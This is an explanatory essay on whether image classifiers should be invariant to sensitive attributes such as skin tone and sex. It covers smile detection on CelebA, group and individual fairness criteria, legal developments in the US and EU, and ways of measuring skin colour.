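# Fairness as Invariance in Computer Vision: Should Sensitive Attributes Be Irrelevant to a Classifier's Output?

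## Image classifiers, sensitive attributes and the demand for invariance

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one of a fixed set of labels, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". A photograph of a person also shows characteristics that may have nothing to do with the label, such as skin tone, apparent sex and approximate age. Researchers call such a characteristic a sensitive attribute if treating people differently because of it is morally or legally suspect. A common idea of fairness holds that sensitive attributes should not affect the output. If only the person's skin tone changed, for example, the classifier should return the same label. In mathematics, this property is called invariance, which means that an output stays the same when the input changes in a stated way.

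Some of the most visible face classifiers in 2026 estimate people's ages. Websites increasingly check how old their visitors are, a lucrative business according to The Star's *The Internet is starting to card everyone* (2026). *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that predicts a person's age from their face without trying to identify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, recorded a mean error of 3.08 years. An error of that size matters little for a 50-year-old visitor but a great deal for a 19-year-old, and services that challenge everyone who looks younger than 25 send some adults to a further check. If the software also underestimated the ages of people with one skin tone, adults with that skin tone would face the extra check more often than other adults of the same age.

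The stakes are higher in face matching, a neighbouring task in which software compares two faces instead of assigning a label. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that NIST's latest results still show demographic disparities. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes police treating candidate matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate. Where police do this, a group with more false matches will suffer more wrongful arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, object to US immigration agents scanning faces in the street with a phone app. Part of their objection is to the reach of the surveillance, which would be the same even if the matcher were equally accurate for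 every group.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A picture 128 pixels high and 128 wide is therefore a list x of 49,152 numbers. A neural network puts x through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The later layers produce a much shorter list, the representation, which ideally keeps only what matters for the task. A final layer turns the representation into a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a face that scores 0.62 gets the label "smiling" and a face that scores 0.48 does not.

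The network's constants, called weights, are set by training, which adjusts them to shrink a penalty for wrong scores on many pictures that people have labelled correctly. The usual penalty is cross-entropy. For a smiling face it equals −log f(x), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so the network can reduce it by using any part of the picture, not just the mouth. If the women in the training pictures smile more often than the men, long hair is weak evidence of a smile, and a network that uses it will lower its penalty on the doubtful cases.

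In a table of loan applicants, an analyst can try to prevent this by deleting the column for sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other columns from which the deleted one can be predicted. A photograph has no such column to delete. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, contrast COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in which race is a column, with image datasets, in which the attribute is implicit in the pixels. None of the 49,152 numbers records the person's sex, and a number that describes a cheek in one picture may describe a wall in the next. Blurring the whole face would leave the tie or the dress in view, and it would also remove the smile.

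### The smile classifier and CelebA

Smile detection is a convenient example for studying invariance because few people would argue that the answer should depend on skin tone or sex, and because the answer is visible in the picture. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) chose it partly because it has harmless uses, such as picking the best shot from a series, and few harmful ones. They distinguished detecting a smile, which is what the classifier does, from inferring that the person is happy, which is much more doubtful.

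CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces that a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong collected from the internet and released in 2015. The official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes/no attributes for each image. Smiling is one of these attributes, and fairness researchers took to the dataset because Male, Young and Pale Skin are also among them. The catalogue *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists gender, age and skin tone as CelebA's sensitive features and cites well over a dozen fairness studies that used it.

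There is some reason to doubt CelebA's labels. A "professional labeling company" supplied them, and the dataset's creators did not describe how. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labeled 1,000 of the images afresh. They disagreed about Smiling on 141 images, Young on 169 and Pale Skin on 237, but Male on only 23. The paper also identifies 5,068 pairs of images that show the same picture of a face. In 196 of those pairs, CelebA labels one copy as smiling and the other as not smiling.

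The "true label" in a smile experiment is a person's judgement, and people disagree about it in roughly one case in seven. The classifier that Denton and colleagues trained agreed with CelebA's labels 89.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the measured error in such experiments is disagreement about what a smile is. Labelling continuous features such as age or skin colour as yes or no adds to the disagreement, because the boundary depends on the annotators and their instructions.

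### The demand as an equation

In its simplest form the demand reads:

f(x) = f(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only in the sensitive attribute.

Here x is the photograph and x′ is a second image of the same person with, say, darker skin. The equation is closely related to individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. A weaker version requires only that the label stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in score from 0.90 to 0.60 violates the equation but leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label. Which version to require depends on how the output is used. Equal labels are not enough, for example, if someone later sorts the pictures by score.

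Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful. A program that gives every image a score of 0.7 satisfies the equation. Requiring invariance only makes sense alongside requiring accuracy, and the interesting cases are those in which the two conflict.

Invariance was familiar in computer vision in a geometric setting, where a cat should remain a cat when someone tilts the camera. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) has a useful notation for this. A function G(x, δ) takes an image x and a setting δ and returns the altered image. For rotation G is known in advance. If δ is the angle, whatever sits at position (u, v) from the centre moves to (u cos δ − v sin δ, u sin δ + v cos δ). The recipe is the same for every picture, requires no knowledge of what the picture shows, and, apart from some lost corners and slight blurring, works in reverse. Two laboratories that rotate the same photograph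 by ten degrees will get practically the same x′, and if the scores differ, they will agree that the classifier has failed. (Models do fail. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) uses functions of just this sort, rotation and scaling, to study how fragile invariance is in models that handle both images and text.)

G is hard to define for skin tone. Multiplying every pixel by 0.7 darkens the wall and the teeth along with the skin, and the result looks like the same person in worse light. Restricting the change to skin requires finding the skin first, and then deciding what should happen to the lips, the shadows and the highlights on the forehead. Apparent sex is harder still, because it requires deciding whether to change the jaw, hair length, beard, makeup and clothes. No parameter like the angle δ settles these choices. Each set of choices defines a different x′ and so a different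 requirement, and the same classifier may meet one and fail another.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* also covers the case in which no formula is available, and proposes learning G from data. The resulting images are often convincing, but a transformation learned from a collection of photographs will tend to reproduce that collection's correlations. If the women in the collection wear more makeup than the men, then "the same face, but female" will probably wear makeup. More data cannot settle whether it should. Under counterfactual fairness, a causal form of the demand for invariance, whatever the attribute causes should change along with it.

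A classifier should be invariant to a transformation only if the transformation doesn't change the correct answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit reader that is invariant to half-turns can't tell the two apart. The same condition applies to the smile classifier, so x′ must show the same expression as x. If the edit that darkens the skin also lifts the corners of the mouth, a changed score isn't evidence of bias.

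### Comparing groups of real photographs

x′ is usually a picture that nobody took, so much of the fairness literature compares groups of real people instead. Y is the true label (1 for smiling), Ŷ is the classifier's label, R is the classifier's score and A is the group. Three criteria are very common.

Demographic parity requires every group to receive a given output at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires this only among people with the same true label: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Calibration by group requires that, among the people in each group who get a score of r, a fraction r are positive: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. If a smile classifier gives 100 men and 100 women a score of 0.8, about 80 of the men and 80 of the women should be smiling.

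Invented counts for a test set of 2,000 photographs make the first two concrete.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually smiling | 600 | 400 |
| of these, given the label "smiling" | 570 | 360 |
| Not smiling | 400 | 600 |
| of these, given the label "smiling" | 60 | 60 |

The classifier labels 630 women (63 percent) and 420 men (42 percent) as "smiling", so it fails demographic parity by 21 percentage points. It also fails equalized odds, which requires it to apply that label at the same rate to women and men who are smiling, and at the same rate to women and men who are not. It detects 570 of the 600 smiling women (95 percent) and 360 of the 400 smiling men (90 percent). It wrongly labels 60 of the 400 women who are not smiling (15 percent) and 60 of the 600 men who are not (10 percent), so the error rates differ even though the number of errors is the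 same.

A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity, because it would label 60 percent of these women and 40 percent of the men as smiling. To reach parity, it would have to misclassify at least 200 faces. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity. They also object that a classifier could identify the smiling women accurately, select the same number of men at random, and still satisfy parity.

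Calibration can also conflict with equalized odds. Suppose engineers adjust the classifier until, in both groups, it detects 90 percent of smiles and wrongly labels 10 percent of non-smiling faces as smiling. It now labels 580 women as smiling, of whom 540 are smiling (93 percent), and 420 men, of whom 360 are smiling (86 percent). Although the error rates match, a "smiling" label is more likely to be correct for women than for men. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. Scores can be calibrated within groups and have equal averages across groups, among both the positives and the negatives, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of positives.

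Invariance can also conflict with calibration by group. Ordinary training tends to produce this calibration without an explicit constraint, but only if the network can tell the groups apart. For example, if women in a population smile more than men, a smile score that ignores sex will be somewhat too low for women with a given ambiguous mouth shape and somewhat too high for men with the same shape.

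The gaps on real pictures look much like those on invented ones. The 2019 smile classifier of Denton and colleagues was about equally accurate on faces with and without the label Male, at 88.4 and 90.0 percent, but it made different kinds of mistakes on each group. It missed 11.2 percent of the men's smiles and 5.0 percent of the women's, and wrongly labelled 11.9 percent of the unsmiling men and 16.5 percent of the unsmiling women as smiling. The thesis *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) still uses this example. It trained a smile classifier on a CelebA sample deliberately skewed towards smiling women and unsmiling men, to test whether a proposed bias measure would detect the skew. The measure was highest for smiling women and lowest for smiling men, in line with the bias in the data.

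The 2019 error rates may arise because the classifier is more likely to report a smile when a face is female, or because the women's photographs contain more half-smiles that annotators had labelled "not smiling". Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious", because they depend only on the joint statistics of output, true label and group, and they prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations in which the dependencies between variables differ. The equation f(x) = f(x′) concerns the classifier's behaviour on a single face, so it can hold when group rates differ or fail when they are equal. For example, a classifier might raise its score for dark skin in outdoor pictures and lower it for dark skin indoors. The two effects could cancel, leaving every group rate equal even though skin tone altered the score of every person in the test set.

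## When an attribute should not matter

Requiring f(x) = f(x′) makes sense only if the attribute that differs between the two pictures is irrelevant to the output. An attribute is evidentially irrelevant if it adds no information about the right answer beyond what the rest of the picture provides, so ignoring it does not reduce accuracy. It is morally irrelevant if it is informative but nobody should use it. Ignoring it may then make the classifier less accurate, and anyone who demands invariance has to accept that loss.

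The evidential ground has an exact form. Let Z stand for everything in the picture that bears on the label, apart from the attribute A. Then A is irrelevant if, for every z and a,

P(Y = 1 | Z = z, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z).

Whether this holds depends on the task and on how much Z reveals. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are smiling, and smiles look the same on both. A sharp picture might show a mouth shape that is 99 times as common among smiling people as among unsmiling ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a smile is then 99.3 percent for a woman and 98.5 percent for a man, so "smiling" is the best label for either. In a blurred picture, the visible mouth shape may be equally common among smiling and unsmiling people. The chance of a smile is then 60 percent for a woman and 40 percent for a man. A classifier that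 uses sex will correctly label 60 percent of these blurred faces, compared with half for one that ignores it.

Smile detection is therefore an easy case only when the picture is clear. When the picture is blurred, invariance has to be justified on moral grounds. A man could reasonably object if software missed his faint smile because other men smile less. The accuracy lost to invariance may also matter little. If annotators tend to label the same half-smile "smiling" on a woman and "not smiling" on a man, using sex will help a classifier match their labels without making it better at detecting smiles.

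### Where the demand fails

Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a patient's sex affects what a scan means. Suppose a certain finding is 20 times as common in people with cancer as in people without it. If one in 100 women had cancer before the scan, the finding raises a woman's risk to about 17 percent. If one in 10,000 men had it, the finding raises a man's risk to only 0.2 percent. A model that gave both patients the same risk would be wrong about at least one of them, and neither would have reason to want that. Developers need the cancer rates among patients who are scanned, though. Men rarely attend routine screening and usually have a scan because of a lump, so cancer is much more common among men in the clinic than among men in general.

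Skin colour affects how skin disease looks. Inflammation that is red on pale skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin. The same disease should get the same diagnosis on anyone, but to reach it a model has to interpret the colour of a patch relative to the skin around it. Darkening a photograph of eczema on pale skin does not produce a realistic photograph of eczema on dark skin, so a changed score on the darkened picture is weak evidence of unfairness. Comparing error rates on real patients is a better test. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act give sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour for diagnosis as an example of a permissible use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

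A camera's automatic exposure, which sets how much light the sensor collects, should also respond to skin tone. Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera that gave every face the same exposure would lose detail in the darker ones. Every face should appear equally clear in the finished photograph, which requires unequal exposures. An engineer could still write this requirement as an invariance, but it would have to apply to the clarity of the photograph instead of the exposure setting.

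A caption can contain some words that should depend on a person's gender and others that should not. If the person in a photograph were a man instead of a woman, the caption "a woman holding a cup" should change to "a man holding a cup", with the rest left the same. The software should not output "woman" because there is a kitchen in the background when the person's gender isn't visible. *BioPro* (2025) proposes this kind of selective fairness for models that handle both images and text. In its experiments, the method reduced gender bias in neutral cases while keeping captions faithful to gender where it was explicit.

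A gender classifier is meant to predict a sensitive attribute, so it would be useless if its output were invariant to gender. Its developers can still require invariance to other attributes, such as skin tone. Whether anyone should build such a classifier is a separate question.

That question is most pressing for software that judges employability from a face. Such a program could give exactly the same score when an editor changes the applicant's skin tone, apparent sex or age, yet still rank applicants by jaw width. Invariance would remove some bad reasons for a decision, but the program would still lack a good one, because a face is not evidence of competence. *FairLens* (2026) tests eight vision-language models on hiring and legal questions about pictured people, and counts "Cannot tell" as the sound answer when neither the picture nor the question supports a judgement. If the question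 states that a candidate is qualified, the model should use that information. The benchmark also measures gaps between groups in the rate of adverse answers. A model that rejected applicants at random would show almost no gap, even when it should have declined to judge them.

### Treating like cases alike

The moral argument for invariance usually starts from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023) connects individual fairness to Aristotle's defence of this principle. For example, Aristotle argues in the *Politics* that if flute players are equally skilled, the better flutes should not go to the better born, since high birth does not improve anyone's playing.

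Applied to the smile classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. If two people are alike in every respect that is relevant to a decision, they should get the same decision.
2. The people in x and x′ differ only in skin tone.
3. Skin tone is not relevant to whether someone is smiling.
4. So the classifier should give x and x′ the same output.

The claim that the pictures differ only in skin tone is factual, and it is hard to establish for photographs. Whether skin tone is irrelevant depends on the task, and it is relevant when the task is setting the camera's exposure.

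The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing. A difference between people is "relevant" if it ought to affect the decision, so the principle requires only that people with no relevant differences get the same decision. A segregationist and a civil rights lawyer could both agree to that and still disagree about whether race is relevant. Once somebody has settled that question, the right treatment follows without any appeal to equality.

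Westen is largely right about where the moral content comes from, but the principle can still be useful as a test. If x and x′ show the same expression and the classifier labels only one of them "smiling", at least one label is wrong, and we can know this without a human label for either picture. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that individual fairness notions should rest on comparisons and that any failure should produce finite evidence of unfairness, which for invariance is a single pair of pictures.

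*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) raises a different worry, that a model that treats similar people similarly may still not treat them as individuals. On one view of justice, people deserve to be assessed case by case, and such a model generalises between people who share the same recorded features. The worry is serious for hiring but minor for detecting smiles, where the picture shows most of what matters.

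### Dwork's condition

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned "alike" into a number. For each task, a function d(x, y) gives the distance between two people, with 0 for people who are the same for the purposes of the task and 1 for people who are very different. The classifier M assigns each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

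D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is called a Lipschitz condition. With only two labels, one common choice of D is simply |f(x) − f(y)|, where f(x) is the probability of the label "smiling".

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. The distance between them is 0.01, because family wealth should not count. Individual fairness requires that their outputs differ by no more than this distance. If the system gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, the outputs are 0.2 apart and the system fails. Invariance is the special case in which the distance d(x, x′) is zero, so the condition becomes f(x) = f(x′).

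Dwork's condition uses probabilities because any strict cutoff can give similar people different outcomes. Suppose an age-checking service lets in everyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and sends everyone else to a further check. Two visitors with estimates of 24.9 and 25.1 get different outcomes, so D = 1, although they are nearly the same age. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a similar formalization of the like-cases principle would rule out legal age limits, such as the minimum age for driving. A classifier can satisfy Dwork's condition by making the chance of a further check fall gradually as estimated age rises, but many people would find random selection stranger than a cutoff.

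Dwork and colleagues let the company choose what it wants to predict, then find the most useful classifier that meets the condition. They show that this search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The condition can reduce accuracy. Suppose that one person is smiling and another is not, but the distance between them is only 0.3. The classifier's chance of mislabelling the smiling person is 1 − f(x), and its chance of mislabelling the other is f(y). These add up to 1 − (f(x) − f(y)), which is at least 0.7 because the condition limits f(x) − f(y) to 0.3. The average error rate for the two people is therefore at least 35 percent, however good the pictures are. For smile detection, such a distance would be a mistake. In other tasks, a regulator might choose it on purpose, because the feature that separates two people is informative but unfair to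 use.

The condition also limits the use of proxies. If the distance function d ignores hair length, two people who differ only in hair length must get the same output, so the classifier can't use long hair as a substitute for sex. However, Dwork and colleagues proved that the condition guarantees demographic parity, or equal rates between two groups, only if the groups as a whole are close to each other under d. If the women in a collection smile more than the men and d tracks smiling, the groups will be further apart under d, and their rates may differ.

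The whole scheme depends on the distance function d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. They admitted that justifying access to such a function was among the most challenging parts of their framework. The "awareness" in the title means that the function can take sensitive attributes into account. They mentioned, for example, that some colleges add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

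### Fleisher's objections

Dwork and colleagues noted that a program satisfies their condition if it gives everyone the same output. Fleisher uses this to argue against defining fairness by that condition. An admissions system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a crime-prediction system whose operators raise everyone's risk score by the same unjustified amount. A defender might reply that these systems are bad or unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who complained of unfairness would be using the word correctly, and that a notion of fairness that permits such decisions does little to help make software more ethical. The objection does not undermine the weaker claim that similar treatment is often necessary for fairness.

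Fleisher next objects to learning the distance function from human judgements about which people are similar, as several research groups have proposed. Asking more people will average out random mistakes, but it will not remove a bias that most of them share. If most annotators see the same neutral mouth as less friendly on a dark face than on a light one, a distance function learned from their judgements would place the two faces far apart and allow the classifier to treat them differently. Fleisher proposes using group criteria as well, since they can reveal a bias that is visible only in aggregate.

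The objection closest to Westen's charge is that writing down d requires already knowing what is fair. Fleisher compares two universities. The first trains its system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the system predicts success well because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Under its distance function, a white applicant with a score of 1400 is close to a black applicant with 1250. Each university can construct a d under which its system satisfies Dwork's condition. Only a moral judgement about the use of race can distinguish the two systems, and the condition doesn't include one.

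The best reply is that the distance function is a way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently, which Fleisher finds promising. Accepting this reply means conceding that the condition cannot define fairness, but a regulator who has already decided what should count needs a definition less than a way to check software.

Fleisher argues that some tasks have no suitable distance function. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has a record of volunteering, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire's test score then rises from 1300 to 1320, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Claire must be as far from the ideal as Bridget with either score. But the higher score clearly brings Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances fits all of these judgments.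 A ranking that left some pairs of applicants uncompared would avoid the contradiction but constrain the system less. The difficulty arises because admissions committees weigh several values that have no common scale, so it hardly affects smile detection, where only one feature matters.

Fleisher also discusses a method by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun that comes very close to demanding invariance, since it requires the output to stay the same when a person's sensitive features change. Fleisher calls it promising but notes that it gives up the benefit of awareness. The second university's policy could never count as fair under such a rule.

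### When groups should get different answers

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that research on language models has taken equal treatment too far. It cites Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. It also cites the compulsory US military draft, which applies to men and not to women, and a shop's ban on headwear, which may need an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks it reviews, a model could do perfectly well on 32 by ignoring group differences.

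They therefore wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second half where the model wrongly distinguishes between the groups. A model with 600 correct distinctions and 300 unwarranted ones would score 600/1,000, or 0.60, for difference awareness and 600/900, or 0.67, for contextual awareness. A model that never distinguished between groups would answer the whole second half correctly but score zero for difference awareness.

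In tests from late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures, though both were nearly perfect on older fairness benchmarks. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" after such an instruction. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness led models to draw more distinctions where they shouldn't have.

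Later work suggests that the models had more of the relevant knowledge than these scores implied. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), a model that has to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step may default to the simpler rule of equal treatment. Splitting the task into two stages improved results significantly across four benchmarks and ten models. Researchers who train for invariance have also begun to check whether their models treat groups the same when they should not. The evaluation in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 of Wang and colleagues' questions, 1,121 of which require different answers for the two groups and 698 of which require equal treatment.

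Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. In image classification, whether a disease looks different on dark skin is a descriptive question, and a classifier that ignores the difference makes mistakes. An example of a normative question is whether a recruiter should make extra efforts to hire from an underrepresented group. People who reject the underlying value can reasonably reject the benchmark's answer. Wang and colleagues also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make group differences seem fixed. Their argument is a good reason to decide task by task whether a sensitive attribute should matter, but it doesn't weaken the case for invariance in smile detection.

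### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice has a substantial adverse effect on one group. Invariance resembles the ban on disparate treatment, because both concern what would have happened to the same person with a different trait. Demographic parity is closer to disparate impact, because both compare groups. Neither match is exact. For instance, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing a business need for it, but the equation for demographic parity has no such exception.

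The two legal concepts can conflict. If a hiring test passes 63 percent of women and 42 percent of men, an employer could close the gap by lowering the pass mark for men. But a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even for affirmative action. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that image classifiers trained for demographic parity can have much the same effect as separate cutoffs by inferring gender from the picture. They argued that such classifiers are likely to be unlawful in many US settings and called for legal reform to allow them. They noted that EU law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact.

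In 2026 the US federal government moved sharply away from disparate impact. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). Under the older approach, a worker had to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, but the worker could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In the Office's view, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.

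Other agencies took similar steps. The Transportation Department announced the next day that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII remains in force because only Congress can repeal it, and the courts may disagree with the Justice Department. Law360's *Employment Authority* described a disparate-impact case on its way to the Supreme Court that could affect employment law more widely.

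The weaknesses of invariance matter more in the US now that federal agencies are much less likely to pursue disparate impact claims. A face-based hiring tool could give an applicant the same score regardless of skin tone and still reject one group far more often because of a correlated feature. Disparate impact is the legal theory that best fits such a case.

### The EU's rules on faces and sensitive data

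The EU's AI Act limits what software may infer from a face. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban is narrow. Sorting people by skin colour is not in itself an inference about race, so it falls outside the ban. Labelling a lawfully acquired dataset is also allowed under the ban, and developers may need to do this to check that the dataset represents different groups.

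Under the European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance, inferring age or gender from a face does not generally count as "high-risk", a category that carries extra duties, because neither is among the kinds of data specially protected by EU privacy law. Inferring ethnic origin does count as high-risk. The line between this and inferring race, which is banned outright, looks thin, and developers will probably want clearer guidance on it. The rules on emotion recognition do not cover the smile classifier, since the Commission holds that observing a smile is not recognising an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, for example, but software that infers they are happy would count as emotion recognition.

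To check whether a classifier treats groups differently, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to which group, but privacy law restricts the collection of data on race or ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, adding an Article 4a that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. The article extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't oblige this wider group to look for bias.

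The duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and employment will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the permission to use sensitive data already applies. It allows a company to use real people's sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Before collecting real people's ethnic origins for an invariance test, a developer will therefore have to consider whether generated faces could reveal the same bias.

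## What a sensitive attribute in an image is

A developer who generates faces to test for racial bias has to decide what makes a face black or white. A generated face has no ancestry or self-identified race, so the developer can only go by how it looks. Photographs of real people pose much the same problem, because most legally protected attributes are facts about a person's body, history or place in society, and a camera records few of them.

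### What a photograph can show

Research on face classifiers often uses "race", "skin tone", "sex" and "gender" loosely, but they are different things.

| Attribute | What it is | What a photograph shows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | The colour of the light that skin reflects | The colour under one set of lights and camera settings |
| Skin type | How skin reacts to the sun | Nothing directly, though viewers guess it from colour |
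| Race | A category tied to ancestry and appearance, whose nature scholars dispute | Features that people associate with a race |
| Sex | Chromosomes, gonads, hormones and other bodily features | A few outward signs, such as a beard |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither | Nothing reliable |
| Gender expression | How a person presents through clothes, hair, makeup and manner | Much of it, for one occasion |
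| Annotator's label | A viewer's judgement about any of these | The cues that the viewer went by |

CelebA's Male column contains labels assigned by annotators. Two people who relabelled some of the dataset's images disagreed about Male far less often than about Pale Skin. That doesn't mean the Male labels are more accurate, because two viewers who both go by hair, makeup and beards will usually agree, even about people whose sex or gender identity they both get wrong.

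### Measuring skin colour

Skin colour is easier to see in a photograph than race, and researchers often use it as a stand-in. The usual measure is the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its response to sunlight. Type I always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, point out that the scale began with four types for white skin and was later extended to brown and darker skin. A portrait doesn't show how skin responds to sunlight, so annotators who assign these types to faces are judging colour, and their own backgrounds affect their answers. The newer Monk Skin Tone scale has ten types and was designed to represent more communities.

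Both scales describe skin along a single line, and Thong and colleagues argue for adding hue, from red to yellow. They use a colour system called CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. They measure skin tone by L* and hue by the angle

h* = arctan(b*/a*),

which is near 0° for red and near 90° for yellow. They call skin light if L* is above 60 and yellow if h* is above 55°. An older measure, the individual typology angle, is arctan((L* − 50)/b*). It leaves out a*, so it can miss differences in redness.

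Suppose two faces both have an L* of 65. One has a* = 15 and b* = 15, and the other has a* = 12 and b* = 18. Their typology angles are 45° and about 40°, so both count as light skin, well above the usual cutoff of 28°. Their hue angles are 45° and about 56°, so Thong and colleagues would count the first as red and the second as yellow.

The distinction between skin tone and hue matters for both datasets and smile detection. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 images derived from CelebA, 47 percent of faces are light and red and only 6 percent are dark and yellow, so a developer who balanced light and dark faces could still have very few dark, yellow ones. When Thong and colleagues used an image generator to redden the skin in these pictures, Microsoft's Azure classifier labelled more unsmiling faces as smiling, and its accuracy on them fell from 80.8 to 69.8 percent. Lightening the skin reduced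 accuracy only to 76.4 percent, so a test that varied only tone would have missed the larger effect.

In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) used the measure to sort photographs into four skin-colour groups. Pictures of the same person often landed in different groups, so the researchers question the measure's practical use. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know how a group of people fares. It matters less for invariance tests, because Thong and colleagues set out to measure apparent colour, which changes with the lighting and is what the classifier receives.

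### Inferring race from a face

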